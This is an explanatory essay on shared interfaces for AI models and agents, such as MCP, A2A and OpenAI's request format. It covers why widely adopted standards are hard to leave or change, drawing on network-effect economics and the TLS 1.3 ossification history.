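# Standard interfaces to AI models and agents, and how hard they are to change

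## The shared interfaces through which AI models and agents are reached

In computing, an interface is the agreed form of the requests and replies that two programs exchange. Most people use artificial intelligence (AI) models through another program, such as a chat app, a code editor or a bank's help desk, and that program needs an interface to reach the model. AI agents, which are models that can act through other software, also need interfaces to reach that software and one another. Competing AI companies have come to share a few of these interfaces because developers can then write a program once and use it with many suppliers.

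Some rules in a shared interface exist to prevent harm, such as requiring an agent to get its user's approval before it deletes a file. Once many programs depend on the interface, can anyone still tighten, relax or remove such a rule, or must its designers get it right at the start?

### One question to a model

Suppose a hiking app asks a language model how high Mount Kenya is. The app is the client, meaning the program that sends the request. The program that answers it, on a computer belonging to the company that offers the model, is the server. Stripped to its essentials, the request looks like this:

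```
POST /v1/chat/completions
{
  "model": "example-model",
  "messages": [
    {"role": "user", "content": "How high is Mount Kenya?"}
  ]
}
```

The top line specifies which service the client wants. Below it, "model" specifies the model, and "messages" holds the text, with a label for who wrote it. The reply uses the same notation and has the model's answer in a fixed place so the app can find it. The exact words matter only because both sides have settled on them. If the app wrote "question" instead of "messages", the server would return an error, even though any human reader could guess what it meant.

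Few developers write such requests by hand. Most use a software development kit (SDK), a library that builds the request, sends it and unpacks the reply. The library handles the details of the interface for thousands of unrelated programs, so many of the people who depend on the interface have never looked at it.

Larger companies often also put a gateway between client and server, a program that routes, checks, logs or translates messages. The makers of the hiking app might use one to cap their spending, or send questions to a second supplier when the first is down. That makes four pieces of software (app, SDK, gateway, server), quite possibly from four organisations, and all four have to agree on the word "messages".

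### Models, tools and other agents

The request about Mount Kenya uses an application programming interface (API), the interface a program offers to other programs that use its services. A model API returns a model's answers. OpenAI designed the format above for its own models, and other companies then copied it. *OpenAI-Compatible APIs*, a guide from the University of California, San Francisco, lists Microsoft's Azure, Anthropic, Cohere, Groq, Hugging Face and Mistral among the suppliers that accept requests in OpenAI's format. Programs for running a model on one's own machine, such as Ollama and vLLM, accept them too. This makes it easy for developers to change supplier. Copies of the format are now widespread, though it has kept changing.

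If the hiker asks whether it will rain on Mount Kenya tomorrow, no model can know the answer from its training. It needs a tool, a function that software can call to look something up or do something, such as fetch a forecast, search a folder, send an email or make a payment. Until recently, each pairing of an AI application with a tool tended to need its own connector. Connecting ten applications to a hundred tools this way takes a thousand connectors. With one common format, each application and each tool needs to be adapted only once, for a total of 110 adaptations.

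The Model Context Protocol (MCP) supplies such a format, and it is now the most widely used standard for connecting AI agents to tools. A protocol is a published set of rules for exchanges between programs, which anyone may implement. Under MCP, whoever has a tool to offer wraps it in a small program, an MCP server, and one server can hold many tools. Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, describe the usual sequence. The application asks the server for a list of its tools. Each entry has a name and a description of the inputs the tool takes, and usually an explanation in ordinary language. The application passes this list to the model along with the user's question. The model picks a tool and fills in the inputs, and the application then sends the call to the server:

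```
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "get_forecast",
    "arguments": {"place": "Mount Kenya", "day": "tomorrow"}
  }
}
```

The weather server returns the forecast to the hiking app, which passes it to the model, and the model writes the answer. The app is a client of two servers, calling the model's server through the model API and the weather server through MCP. The model itself never sends or receives MCP messages.

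In an ordinary program, a programmer decides in advance which function to call. With MCP, the model chooses a tool by reading the descriptions, which matters for safety because the wording of a description can change what the agent does (Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026, *MCP-Eco*). Agents are also using more tools that change something outside the agent, such as a file or an account. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, sorted 177,436 public MCP tools by what they let an agent do and estimated their use from downloads. Tools that make such changes rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% by February 2026.

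Agents also hand work to other agents, which calls for a different kind of protocol. *A Survey of AI Agent Protocols* (Yang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes protocols that connect agents to data sources or tools from those that connect agents to each other. The leading protocol between agents is Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025. Under A2A, an agent publishes an "agent card" that lists its abilities and address in a fixed format. Any other agent that finds the card can then send work to that agent.

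Jones and Blount (2026), in *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem*, describe a restaurant's agent that urgently needs to order ingredients. It uses MCP to read the restaurant's own inventory system and A2A to deal with the suppliers' agents, which can quote a price and a delivery date. A2A treats the order as a task with its own state because both agents have to keep track of it while it stays open, whereas a stock lookup ends once the number is returned.

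A2A has less of a track record than MCP, but it is already in use. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), more than 150 organisations back it, and the phone maker Huawei uses it to connect its built-in assistant to the agents inside other companies' apps. IBM merged its rival Agent Communication Protocol into A2A in August 2025.

### How a format becomes a standard

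No law requires anyone to use OpenAI's format, MCP or A2A. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) uses a classification by Brad Biddle to describe how a format can become a standard without such a law.

A formal standards body, an industry consortium or a single company can write a standard interface. Standards from formal bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), an agency of the United Nations, carry official recognition. Consortia have no authority from governments, but the companies and engineers who will build the interface take part in writing the standard. Bucknall and colleagues count the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains most of the internet's protocols, as a consortium. A single company can publish a format and promote it until others adopt it. An interface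 that most parties use, although no standards body or law requires it, is a de facto standard.

A standard with official backing can still lose to a rival, as a well-known case from the history of the internet shows. In the 1980s, ISO and a forerunner of the ITU's standards arm developed the Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) family of network protocols. The European Community endorsed it, as did IBM and other large manufacturers. Its competitor was TCP/IP, a pair of protocols that universities and research laboratories already used. OSI's committees aimed to complete the specifications before working software existed, and reconciling so many interests made the specifications enormous. The engineers behind TCP/IP wanted running code alongside each proposal. By the early 1990s, as Bucknall and colleagues recount, many of the ISO committees were coordinating their work on OSI by email sent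 over TCP/IP. OSI then more or less disappeared as a working system.

AI interfaces have so far followed the same pattern, with companies moving first and official bodies following later. The formats in daily use came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI's model API is the clearest example of a single company's format that others copied. MCP also began as one company's format, then moved to a consortium. Among official bodies, the ITU has begun work on standards for AI agents, and the United States' National Institute of Standards and Technology started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in 2026.

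### MCP from one company to a foundation

MCP started as an internal project at Anthropic. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) dates the idea to the summer of 2024, when David Soria Parra pitched it to a colleague, Justin Spahr-Summers. Anthropic released it on 25 November 2024. The company's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* describes the problem as fragmentation, with every new data source needing its own custom connection. Anthropic published the specification with SDKs and ready-made servers for popular systems such as Google Drive, Slack and GitHub. It also built support into its own desktop app, so developers could have something working on the first day without waiting for anyone else to adopt the protocol. Early adopters included the financial technology company Block and the sales software company Apollo.

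MCP went from one company's format to an industry's four months later, when a competitor adopted it. On 26 March 2025 OpenAI's developer account announced, in a post that Willison (2025) reproduced, that developers could now connect MCP servers to agents built with OpenAI's kit, and that support in its API and the ChatGPT desktop app would follow. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI adds support for Anthropic's MCP LLM connectivity protocol* (2025) describes the move as notable partly because Anthropic was OpenAI's best-funded startup rival. OpenAI could have promoted its own format, as it had already done with great success for model access. Anyone who wrote an MCP server after that date could expect customers of both companies to use it.

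MCP's specification was also changing during this period. Its versions, called revisions, are named by date. The revision of 26 March 2025 added remote servers and a way to check that a client has permission to use them, and two more revisions followed in June and November. Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and the code editor Cursor adopted MCP within about a year of its release.

In December 2025 Anthropic transferred MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the non-profit Linux Foundation. Anthropic, Block and OpenAI founded the fund with support from Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Cloudflare and Bloomberg. In *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*, Anthropic presented the transfer as a way to keep MCP neutral between vendors and said that the way the project made decisions would not change. Google's A2A joined the foundation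 in August 2026, which put the main protocol for tools and the main protocol between agents in the same organisation.

### How large MCP has become

Published figures for MCP's size differ by a factor of more than a hundred, because they count different things.

The largest numbers describe published code, whether or not anyone runs it. Tang and colleagues gathered 368,754 valid listings from 17 online marketplaces for MCP servers. Many projects were listed on several marketplaces, and merging the duplicates left 124,267 distinct projects. The researchers extracted 1,328,233 tools from the source code of the projects written in the seven most common programming languages.

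Tounoussi and colleagues drew on directories, software registries and code search, and had 78,302 candidate server projects and 284,845 tool records when they froze their collection on 23 June 2026. They took the tool records from one directory and from servers that answered when contacted, which helps explain why their figure is so much smaller. They call the projects "candidates" because some will turn out not to be MCP servers, and they warn that their counts describe the collection, not the whole population.

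Scans have confirmed far fewer servers running on the open internet. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports about 640 confirmed live servers across four scans in July 2026. It calls this a conservative lower bound, because the internet-scanning company Censys had estimated more than 21,000 MCP-related endpoints in May. The set of confirmed servers also changes quickly. Of the 464 that the third scan confirmed, 193 were missing from the fourth, three days later. Internet scans miss servers that run on a user's own computer, a setup MCP has supported since its release.

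SDK downloads are the best measure of growth. Soria Parra and Delimarsky report more than 90 million monthly downloads in November 2025 and more than 700 million in the 30 days to 23 November 2026. Downloads since launch total more than 5 billion, with over 4.5 billion in the last year. The monthly figures cover the Python, TypeScript, C#, Rust and Ruby SDKs, but include C# and Rust only where monthly data exist.

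A download is one fetch of the library from a public registry. Automated systems fetch it again each time they rebuild a program, so 700 million downloads could come from a much smaller number of developers, and nobody has published a count of the developers. Rebuilding is less likely to explain the nearly eightfold rise in a year, since it inflated the earlier figure too.

Claude's own directory, which is what ordinary users see, listed just over 950 MCP servers in July 2026, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) says that millions of people use them every day. Since more than 100,000 projects have been published, this suggests that a small fraction of the servers may account for much of the everyday use.

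## How wide adoption makes an interface costly to leave

MCP is downloaded 700 million times a month, but that popularity doesn't establish whether its users could leave it for something better. An interface is entrenched when people keep using it because it is hard to leave, whatever its merits. The test is whether people would switch to a replacement that would serve everyone better if everyone used it. If they wouldn't, the interface is entrenched, and the bigger the improvement they would pass up, the more entrenched it is.

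A widely used product can still be easy to leave. Millions of people may check the same weather website, but any of them could switch to another tomorrow and lose nothing. A file format that only two hospitals use can be very hard to leave if each needs it to read the other's records.

Entrenchment also differs from dependence on one supplier. A developer can drop OpenAI and keep using OpenAI's request format. Each company that copied this format made developers less dependent on OpenAI and gave them another reason to stay with the format. Ossification is a separate problem, in which a protocol can no longer change because deployed software rejects messages that the protocol allows. People may still be free to leave an ossified protocol.

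### Switching costs and network effects

A developer who leaves an interface has to rewrite code, test it again and learn new rules. This switching cost doesn't depend on how many other people use the interface. The developer also loses the benefits of sharing an interface with others. These benefits come from a network effect, in which an interface becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. *Path Dependence*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of economic history, gives the example of railways, which benefit when more of the railways they connect with use the same track gauge.

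*Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) distinguishes direct network effects from indirect ones. The effect is direct when a telephone becomes more useful as soon as another household gets one. It is indirect when a computer becomes more useful because other people buy the same model and software companies then write more programs for it. The network effects of AI interfaces are mostly indirect. A developer gains nothing directly when a stranger adopts MCP, but each new application that can call MCP servers gives people a reason to write more servers, which make the applications more useful.

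Katz and Shapiro modeled firms competing under these conditions. Each buyer places a basic value on a product, which varies from person to person, plus an amount that rises with the number of people the buyer expects to be in its network. Buyers have to guess how large each network will be before they choose, and Katz and Shapiro consider only the outcomes in which those guesses turn out to be right. When all the firms' products are compatible, there is exactly one such outcome. When the products are incompatible, there can be several, even with the same costs and tastes. In some, several firms share the market, and in others one firm has all of it. If buyers expect a firm to dominate, they will pay more for its product, and it does dominate.

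In the model, firms with large networks or good reputations also tend to oppose compatibility, even when it would leave society better off. Small firms tend to favour it, sometimes even when it costs more than it is worth. OpenAI's decision to support MCP fits the model poorly if the relevant network is the number of people using each company's chat app, because OpenAI had many more. It fits better if the relevant network is the stock of ready-made MCP servers, because Anthropic's protocol had a four-month head start.

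Farrell and Klemperer's survey *Coordination and Lock-In* (2006) distinguishes the switching costs that one user bears alone from collective switching costs, which arise because early choices constrain the people who choose later. A group can face high collective switching costs even if each member could rewrite their own code in an afternoon.

### A worked example

A simple illustrative model combines these costs. Suppose 1,000 developers use an old interface. It is worth 10 to each of them for what it does, plus 0.01 for every developer who uses it, so each gets 10 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 20. A new interface does the job better, so it is worth 16 to each developer, plus 0.01 for every developer who uses it. Switching costs each developer 2, and programs on one interface cannot reach programs on the other.

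If everyone moves, each developer gets 16 + 10 − 2 = 24, a gain of 4. A developer who moves alone gets 16 + 0.01 − 2 = 14.01, a loss of almost 6. So nobody wants to move alone, although all of them would be better off if everyone moved.

Let a be the basic value of the old interface, c the basic value of the new one, b the value that each user adds, N the number of users and s the switching cost. A joint move pays when

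c − a > s

and a lone move pays only when

c − a > s + b(N − 1).

Here c − a is 6, which is enough for a joint move, which needs an improvement of more than 2, but not for a lone move, which needs one of more than 11.99. Wider adoption makes a lone move harder to justify. With 2,000 users, a lone mover would need an improvement of more than 21.99, while a joint move would still need only more than 2. Tools that make code easier to rewrite, such as AI coding agents, lower s, but even if s fell to zero, a lone mover among the original 1,000 users would need an improvement of more than 9.99. The old interface's existing users also draw newcomers to it. A developer who arrives as user number 1,001 has nothing to rewrite, but still gets 20.01 from the old interface and only 16.01 from the new one.

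What each developer gets depends on how many have already moved:

| Developers who have moved | Value to each who moved | Value to each who stayed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20.00 |
| 1 | 14.01 | 19.99 |
| 300 | 17.00 | 17.00 |
| 601 | 20.01 | 13.99 |
| 1,000 | 24.00 | – |

When 300 developers have moved, the two values are equal. After that, each remaining developer gains by moving, so the rest follow. But the value to each of the first 300 has fallen from 20 to 17, and they come out ahead only when more than 600 have moved.

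### Who goes first

*Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) analyzes the position that those first 300 developers are in. When a transition must be gradual, early adopters bear a disproportionate share of the burden of being incompatible with everyone else. This can produce what Farrell and Saloner call excess inertia, in which people stay with an old standard although a change would be better overall.

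They later compared the users to horses and penguins, as Farrell and Klemperer recount. Horses tied to one another do not wander far, because none can set off alone and standing still is the easiest thing to agree on. Penguins want to dive for fish, but each would like another to go first and find out whether there is a predator in the water. The developers in the worked example may be like the horses, all willing to move but unsure whether the rest will, or like the penguins, confident that the move will catch on but unwilling to be among the first 300.

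But *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (Farrell and Saloner, 1985) shows that an industry won't get stuck with an inferior standard if all its firms want the same thing and have complete information. Suppose 1,000 developers would all prefer to switch together. Once 999 have moved, the last will follow. The one before can count on that and will move too, and so on back to the first, who can move knowing that everyone else will too. With incomplete information, the industry can still fail to switch, a problem called excess inertia. Farrell and Klemperer find the argument fairly convincing for two groups of users but much less so for many, because the first mover has to trust a chain of reasoning with about as many links as there are users.

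Users can try to agree in advance through a standards body, one of the routes to compatibility that Farrell and Simcoe (2011) describe in *Four Paths to Compatibility*, but negotiation is often slow. If a standard needs near-unanimous consent, each party can hold out, hoping the others will give way first. In Timothy Simcoe's data on the Internet Engineering Task Force, which Farrell and Klemperer cite, delays were longer where commercial interests were stronger. Even an agreed date may slip. In a model by Ostrovsky and Schwarz, every user picks a day to switch but cannot hit it exactly. Nobody wants to be first, so each aims to switch slightly later than the rest, and under some conditions the switch never happens, even though everyone would gain from it.

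Another of Farrell and Simcoe's routes is to follow a leader. In the worked example, a company whose software sets the interface for 601 developers gains by moving them all at once, without waiting for anyone else. A company whose software sets it for 300 takes a temporary loss, but its move leads the rest to follow. Farrell and Klemperer conclude that markets with at least one highly concentrated layer are less prone to this kind of trap. AI has such layers. Many people wrote the published MCP servers, but a few companies make the best-known applications that call them, and most developers use a small number of SDKs. A coordinated move away from MCP is therefore probably easier than the number of servers would suggest.

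A leader can also pull developers onto an interface that leaves them worse off. Suppose the new interface has a basic value of only 11, which is 1 more than the old one's, and still costs 2 to adopt. If a large company moves 550 developers across, the next one gets 14.51 by following and 14.50 by staying. The rest follow, and everyone ends with 19 instead of 20. Farrell and Saloner (1986) call the general problem excess momentum, which can arise because adopting the new standard strands the people who still use the old one. *Neo-Luddite's Lament* (Ellison and Fudenberg, 2000) describes software users who complain that companies exploit network effects to force them into upgrades they do not want.

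### Early luck and the QWERTY keyboard

If newcomers choose the interface that already has the most users, it matters a great deal who happened to adopt early. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) studies people choosing one after another between technologies that improve as more people adopt them.

In a simple version, people choose between two technologies, A and B. Half prefer A by 2 points and half prefer B by 2 points, they arrive in random order, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 points to its value. At first everyone picks their favourite. But if A gets more than 20 adopters ahead, people who prefer B will choose A too, and B will gain no more users. Until then, each arrival is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one, so one technology eventually gets that far ahead, after 441 arrivals on average. Which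 one does depends only on the order in which people arrive.

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), an earlier version of the work, Arthur listed the properties of such a process. The result may be inefficient even if every choice was rational, and it cannot be predicted from supply and demand alone. Once market shares have locked in, ordinary policy measures such as a modest tax or subsidy may not shift them. Farrell and Klemperer point out that Arthur's adopters care only about earlier adopters, which suits a technology that improves with experience better than it suits a network, where future members matter too. But leaving out future adopters may understate the problem, because an early lead becomes even more powerful if people expect the current leader to stay ahead.

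The best-known supposed case is QWERTY, the standard English keyboard layout. In 1985 the economist Paul David argued that it won through small historical accidents, such as an exceptionally good typist using it to win a prominent typing contest. David held that it survives although other layouts, notably the Dvorak Simplified Keyboard, are better. People who already type on QWERTY would have to retrain, and newcomers learn it because schools teach it and other people's keyboards use it.

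Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this in 1990. As Farrell and Klemperer summarise their case, the evidence that Dvorak is faster is mixed and weak, and QWERTY's disadvantage may be no more than a few per cent. If so, trained typists may be right not to retrain, and the market has not failed. Liebowitz and Margolis also argued that keyboards competed vigorously at the time, so the winner presumably suited the typists of the day. They also doubt other famous cases, including the claim that the VHS video format beat a superior rival, Betamax.

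Farrell and Klemperer reply with a calculation about newcomers, who have nothing to unlearn. If a typist types for a fifth of the working day and QWERTY is 5% slower, choosing QWERTY costs about 1% of earnings, so newcomers who choose it anyway must value its network of users at least that much. If network effects were instead weak and newcomers chose QWERTY on its merits, the layout would have to be close to ideal for many languages and for more than a century of changing machines. Farrell and Klemperer find that hard to believe. They concede that case studies rarely allow a direct test of whether a different standard would have been better.

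Liebowitz and Margolis's objection is a good reason not to conclude that an interface is bad just because nobody leaves it. It is a weaker argument against the idea of entrenchment, because an interface can be hard to leave and still be the best one available.

They also argue more generally that a large unclaimed gain gives somebody a reason to organise the move. In the worked example, the 1,000 developers would gain 4,000 between them by moving. Paying each of the first 300 just enough to make moving worthwhile at that moment would cost 900 in total, and the rest would then move without being paid. An entrepreneur who owned the new interface could pay the 900 and hope to recover it later through higher prices. So the trap should be rarest where somebody owns the replacement and can charge for it. Open protocols are a harder case because a successor to MCP would probably be free to use,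 as MCP is, and whoever paid for the move would have to earn the money back some other way, for example by selling more access to models.

### What a converter changes

A converter is software that translates between two interfaces, so a developer can switch to a new interface without losing contact with the users of the old one. Gateways that translate requests between different suppliers' model APIs are converters.

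Suppose a converter keeps a share t of the old users reachable. In the worked example, a developer who moves alone then gets 16 for the new interface itself, 0.01 for being on it and 9.99 × t for the old users still reachable, minus the cost of 2. That total exceeds the 20 from staying once t passes about 0.6, so even an imperfect converter can make it worthwhile for developers to move without coordinating. Running both interfaces side by side has a similar effect but requires maintaining two sets of code.

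Sen, Jin and colleagues (2009), in *Modeling the dynamics of network technology adoption and the role of converters*, found a threshold of nearly the same form in a fuller model. A new technology that would otherwise disappear can survive if its converter is good enough to make up for the old technology's network, after allowing for differences in quality and price. They assumed that switching is free, but reported that the main results held when they added a switching cost.

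Converters can also have unwelcome effects in their model, because they help the old technology too. In one example, a better newcomer takes the whole market if there are no converters, but shares it with the old technology if converters are perfect. A better converter can even reduce the total number of users. Sen and colleagues describe a video-calling service with a high-definition version and a cheaper standard one, and a converter that lets people with the cheaper version watch high-definition pictures. If the converter improves, some people switch to the cheaper version. With fewer high-definition pictures to watch, the service becomes less attractive to everyone on the cheaper version, and some of them stop using it. In other cases the market never settles and users keep switching back and forth, which does not happen in the model without converters.

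### When the benefit goes to other people

In the worked example so far, the developers who pay for the move also gain from it. Many safety measures instead benefit people other than those who pay for them. For example, whoever installs a check on an agent's identity spends time and money on it, but much of the benefit may go to people whose accounts a fake agent would otherwise have raided.

Suppose the new interface is better by 1 for the developer who adopts it, and each move also brings other people gains worth 5. The total improvement is still 6 and the cost is still 2, so each move is worth making for society as a whole. But even with a perfect converter (t = 1), a developer who moves gets 11 + 10 − 2 = 19, and one who stays gets 20. Trust and information do not help either, since staying is better whatever the others do. If the people who benefit are other developers on the same interface,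 a binding agreement to move would leave each of them better off by 4, although each would be tempted to break it. If outsiders benefit instead, the developers have no reason to make such an agreement.

A converter can even hinder the switch here. Without one, a company that moves 550 developers would still cause the other 450 to follow. They would do so reluctantly and each end up 1 worse off, while other people would gain 5 for each developer who moved. With a perfect converter, developers who stay behind lose nothing, so the other 450 remain on the old interface. The converter does make each developer easier to persuade, because moving alone leaves a developer only 1 worse off instead of 10.99. Cutting the switching cost from 2 to less than 1 would then be enough to make developers move, and so would a penalty of more than 1 for staying.

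Bucknall and colleagues see a similar problem in the history of internet security, where protocols such as HTTPS, which encrypts web traffic, spread slowly although the technology worked. In some cases they describe, a secure protocol does almost nothing for any one adopter until the others adopt it. In the worked example, the early movers' private gain would then be close to zero, and cutting the switching cost below 1 would no longer be enough.

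They add a psychological obstacle. People who have been using an insecure version may compare the price of a secure one with what they pay now, and refuse a price they would have accepted if the insecure version had never existed. The worked example leaves out this effect, which would make a late change even harder. Bucknall and colleagues argue that MCP meets the conditions for such a problem, since network effects tie its users together, but they do not claim to have shown that MCP has already fallen behind on security.

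## Why software already in use rejects valid changes

Designers can leave room in a protocol for later changes, so that its users do not have to move to a rival. New software then uses a new feature where it can, and old software ignores it. This only works if old software accepts messages that the rules allow but that nobody has sent before. Much old software rejects them, and the protocol becomes hard to change, or ossifies. In the worked example, developers stayed on the old interface because moving on their own was not worthwhile. Ossification can block even a worthwhile change, because somebody else's software cuts the connection.

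### How room for change disappears

Suppose a protocol has a field for its version number. Under its rules, a server that receives a higher number than it knows should answer with the highest version it does know. At first only version 1 exists, and a programmer writes a server that closes the connection on any number except 1. This breaks the rule, but every client sends a 1, so the server passes its tests and thousands of companies install it. Ten years later some clients start to send a 2, and the server closes the connection. The companies that run it have no reason to think it faulty, because it has worked for ten years.

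Sullivan (2017), in *Why TLS 1.3 isn't in browsers yet*, traces the problem to a lack of warning, since a mistake in handling future versions breaks nothing until a future version arrives. He repeats the engineer Adam Langley's comparison of an unused part of a protocol to a door hinge that rusts shut because nobody opens the door.

If an updated browser cannot open a site that the previous version opened, most people will conclude that the update broke it, even when the fault is in the site's old software. In *Long-Term Viability of Protocol Extension Mechanisms*, a document from the Internet Architecture Board, Thomson and Pauly (2021) argue that even rare failures can put developers off a new feature if the failures make one product less reliable than its rivals.

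Multipath TCP and TCP Fast Open both extend TCP, the protocol that carries most internet connections. Multipath TCP lets one connection use several routes at once. If a device on the way blocks it, the connection continues as ordinary TCP, so engineers can use the extension wherever it works. TCP Fast Open, which shortens the start of a connection, depends on nearly every route accepting it. Very few routes rejected it, but they were enough to prevent its deployment.

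### The long delay of TLS 1.3

Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the protocol that encrypts traffic between a browser and a secure website. The browser's first message gives the newest version it supports, and the server replies with the newest version that both support. In these messages, TLS 1.0 is numbered 3.1 and TLS 1.2 is numbered 3.3, because TLS grew out of an older protocol called SSL 3.0. A browser that sent 3.8 to a server whose newest version was 3.3 should get 3.3 back.

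When browsers introduced TLS 1.2, many older servers disconnected instead of negotiating an older version. Browser makers did not want to break those sites, and the servers were still not fixed after a year, so most browsers retried failed connections with older and older versions, down to SSL 3.0. An attacker on the network could fake a failure to force a downgrade to an older, weaker version. In October 2014 Bodo Möller published POODLE, an attack on SSL 3.0 that used these downgrades. Most of the affected sites eventually repaired their servers, and Firefox removed the retries in 2015 and Chrome in 2016.

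TLS 1.3, the largest change in the protocol's history, was going to use the version number 3.4. Its designers assumed that operators had learned from POODLE, and by mid-2016 the specification had been through 15 drafts. Internet scans then found that many servers still disconnected when they received 3.4. Many measurements put the failure rate above 3%, and browser makers did not want to bring back the retries.

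David Benjamin proposed giving up on the old field. A browser that supports TLS 1.3 now puts the number for TLS 1.2 there and lists the versions it really supports in an extension, an optional block of data that a message can carry. In simplified form:

```
version:             3.3        (old field, frozen)
supported_versions:  3.4, 3.3   (new extension)
```

Most old servers already ignored extensions they did not recognise, so they read the version number 3.3 and answered with TLS 1.2. New servers read the extension listing the client's supported versions and chose 3.4, which is TLS 1.3.

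That solved most of the problem with servers, but not the problem with middleboxes, which are devices or programs on the network between client and server that inspect, filter or alter traffic. Many companies use them to look for threats, and some internet providers use them to block banned sites. When Chrome and Firefox switched on TLS 1.3 for some of their users in February 2017, many more connections failed than the browser makers had expected. Some users could not make a TLS 1.3 connection to any website.

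Sullivan gives success rates for those tests and for later ones, in which the engineers had disguised TLS 1.3 as TLS 1.2:

| Test | TLS 1.2 | TLS 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox to Cloudflare, before the disguise | 97.8% | 96.1% |
| Chrome to Gmail, before the disguise | 98.3% | 92.3% |
| Firefox, with the disguise | 98.42% | 98.37% |
| Chrome, with the disguise | 98.6% | 98.8% |

Some connections fail with any TLS version, so the gap between the columns matters more than the rates themselves. For Chrome, TLS 1.3 at first caused about 6 extra failures in every 100 connections. The gap depended heavily on who measured it. Rescorla (2017), in *Update on TLS 1.3 Middlebox Issues*, put the extra failures at almost none for Facebook, about 1.5% for Firefox and about 3.4% for Chrome. He noted that the three teams used different methods and mixes of home, office and mobile users.

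Some of the failures came from devices that "fail closed", meaning they block whatever they do not understand. *Can I haz TLS 1.3 ?* (Böck, 2017) quotes Rich Salz describing routers, gateways and load balancers that did this. Other failures came from middleboxes that treated fields that no longer had a purpose as essential. TLS 1.3 dropped several such fields, which had been in every version since SSL 3.0. The makers of these middleboxes had often tested against the traffic they saw on the network, and all of it had those fields.

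The engineers put the fields back and made the opening messages look as if the browser were resuming an earlier connection. Cloudflare explains that when a connection was resumed, older versions of TLS already left the server's certificate, its proof of identity, out of the visible messages, so middleboxes did not expect to see one. Chrome then switched on TLS 1.3 for everyone in version 65, and Firefox in version 60. TLS 1.3's share of the TLS connections to Cloudflare's sites rose from 0.06% in December 2017 to between 5% and 6% by May 2018.

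Rescorla called the changes annoying but superficial, since they left the cryptography alone. But they delayed adoption. Cloudflare had supported TLS 1.3 on its servers for more than a year before any major browser turned it on by default. IETF's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (2026), the standard published this July, still requires a server that chooses TLS 1.3 to put TLS 1.2's number in the frozen field. Rescorla, who wrote the standard, also kept an appendix on "Middlebox Compatibility Mode".

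### Sending values that mean nothing

Benjamin (2020) also proposed a way to keep the rest of TLS open to change. *Applying Generate Random Extensions And Sustain Extensibility (GREASE) to TLS Extensibility* reserves 16 values for extensions and version numbers, and more for other lists in the first message, and guarantees that none of them will ever mean anything. A browser picks some at random and sends them among the real ones. A correct server ignores them, as it must ignore any value it does not know. A faulty server fails at once, while its makers are still testing it and few people have installed it.

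The test is designed to stop programmers from getting round it. The 16 meaningless values are scattered through the available numbers, so a server's programmer has no easy range to single out. A browser must end the connection if the server selects one of these values, and it should not retry without one after a failure, since that would hide the fault again.

Randomness can hide faults too. Suppose a server fails only when a meaningless value comes last in a list, which happens in 1 connection in 10. If the browser automatically retries after a failure, both attempts fail only 1 time in 100, and people may blame the network. Benjamin therefore suggests a balance. A browser release that always puts the value in the same place tests fewer cases, but a server that mishandles one of them will fail every time.

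GREASE has uncovered real faults in TLS, but Thomson and Pauly say that nobody has proved it effective more generally. It only tests whether software ignores an unknown value, and a new feature usually requires more than that. It also could not have kept the old version field usable. A browser that sent a meaningless high number there would be indicating support for every version below it, whereas a list lets the server pick only versions the browser has named.

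Sullivan adds that GREASE checks servers but does little about middleboxes. Servers can also pass its checks and still fail. A security library from the company RSA had used extension number 40 for an experiment, and TLS 1.3 later gave the same number to one of its essential extensions. Some printers still used the library in late 2017, and they failed on TLS 1.3 even though they might have ignored any other unknown number.

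### Encrypting what intermediaries need not see

A middlebox cannot come to depend on data it cannot read. QUIC, a newer protocol that browsers can use in place of TCP, therefore encrypts most of its control data. TCP sends details such as packet numbers unencrypted, so any device on the route can read them.

Some data has to stay readable, at least so that packets reach the right connection. Thomson (2021), in *Version-Independent Properties of QUIC*, lists the few features that every future version must keep, and allows everything else to change. The first bit of a packet shows whether it has a long or a short header. A long header has a version number and two connection identifiers with their lengths, and a short header has one identifier. The message that lists the versions one side supports also has a fixed format.

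Thomson also lists 17 statements that people might wrongly assume are true of all versions, for example that the client always sends first or that the second bit of every packet is always 1. The list warns makers of middleboxes about patterns they will see on the network. They don't have to read it, though, and Thomson concedes that many such traits of the first version remain visible.

Encryption also can't hide a message from the server, which has to read it. Thomson and Pauly note that the programs at the two ends of a connection cause most of the problems they describe, and encryption doesn't prevent those problems. Some networks also block UDP, the older protocol that carries QUIC, so programs that use QUIC need a fallback.

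Hiding a protocol's control data from careless middleboxes also hides it from careful ones, which network operators may have good reasons to use for inspecting traffic.

### Using every extension point

Thomson and Pauly consider regular use the most reliable way to keep software accepting valid changes. Their best examples are the headers of email and of HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages. A header is a line with a name and a value, such as the "Subject" line of an email. People invent new headers all the time, so programs constantly receive unknown ones and have to ignore them. An email program that could not handle headers could not deliver a message, so a programmer would notice the fault immediately. HTTP headers have well-known design flaws, but new ones still spread without much trouble.

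Internet telephony took its headers from the same design, but adding features to it has been harder. Many phone systems route each call through an intermediary, and these intermediaries generally drop headers they do not know. New features still spread, but only as fast as operators update the intermediaries.

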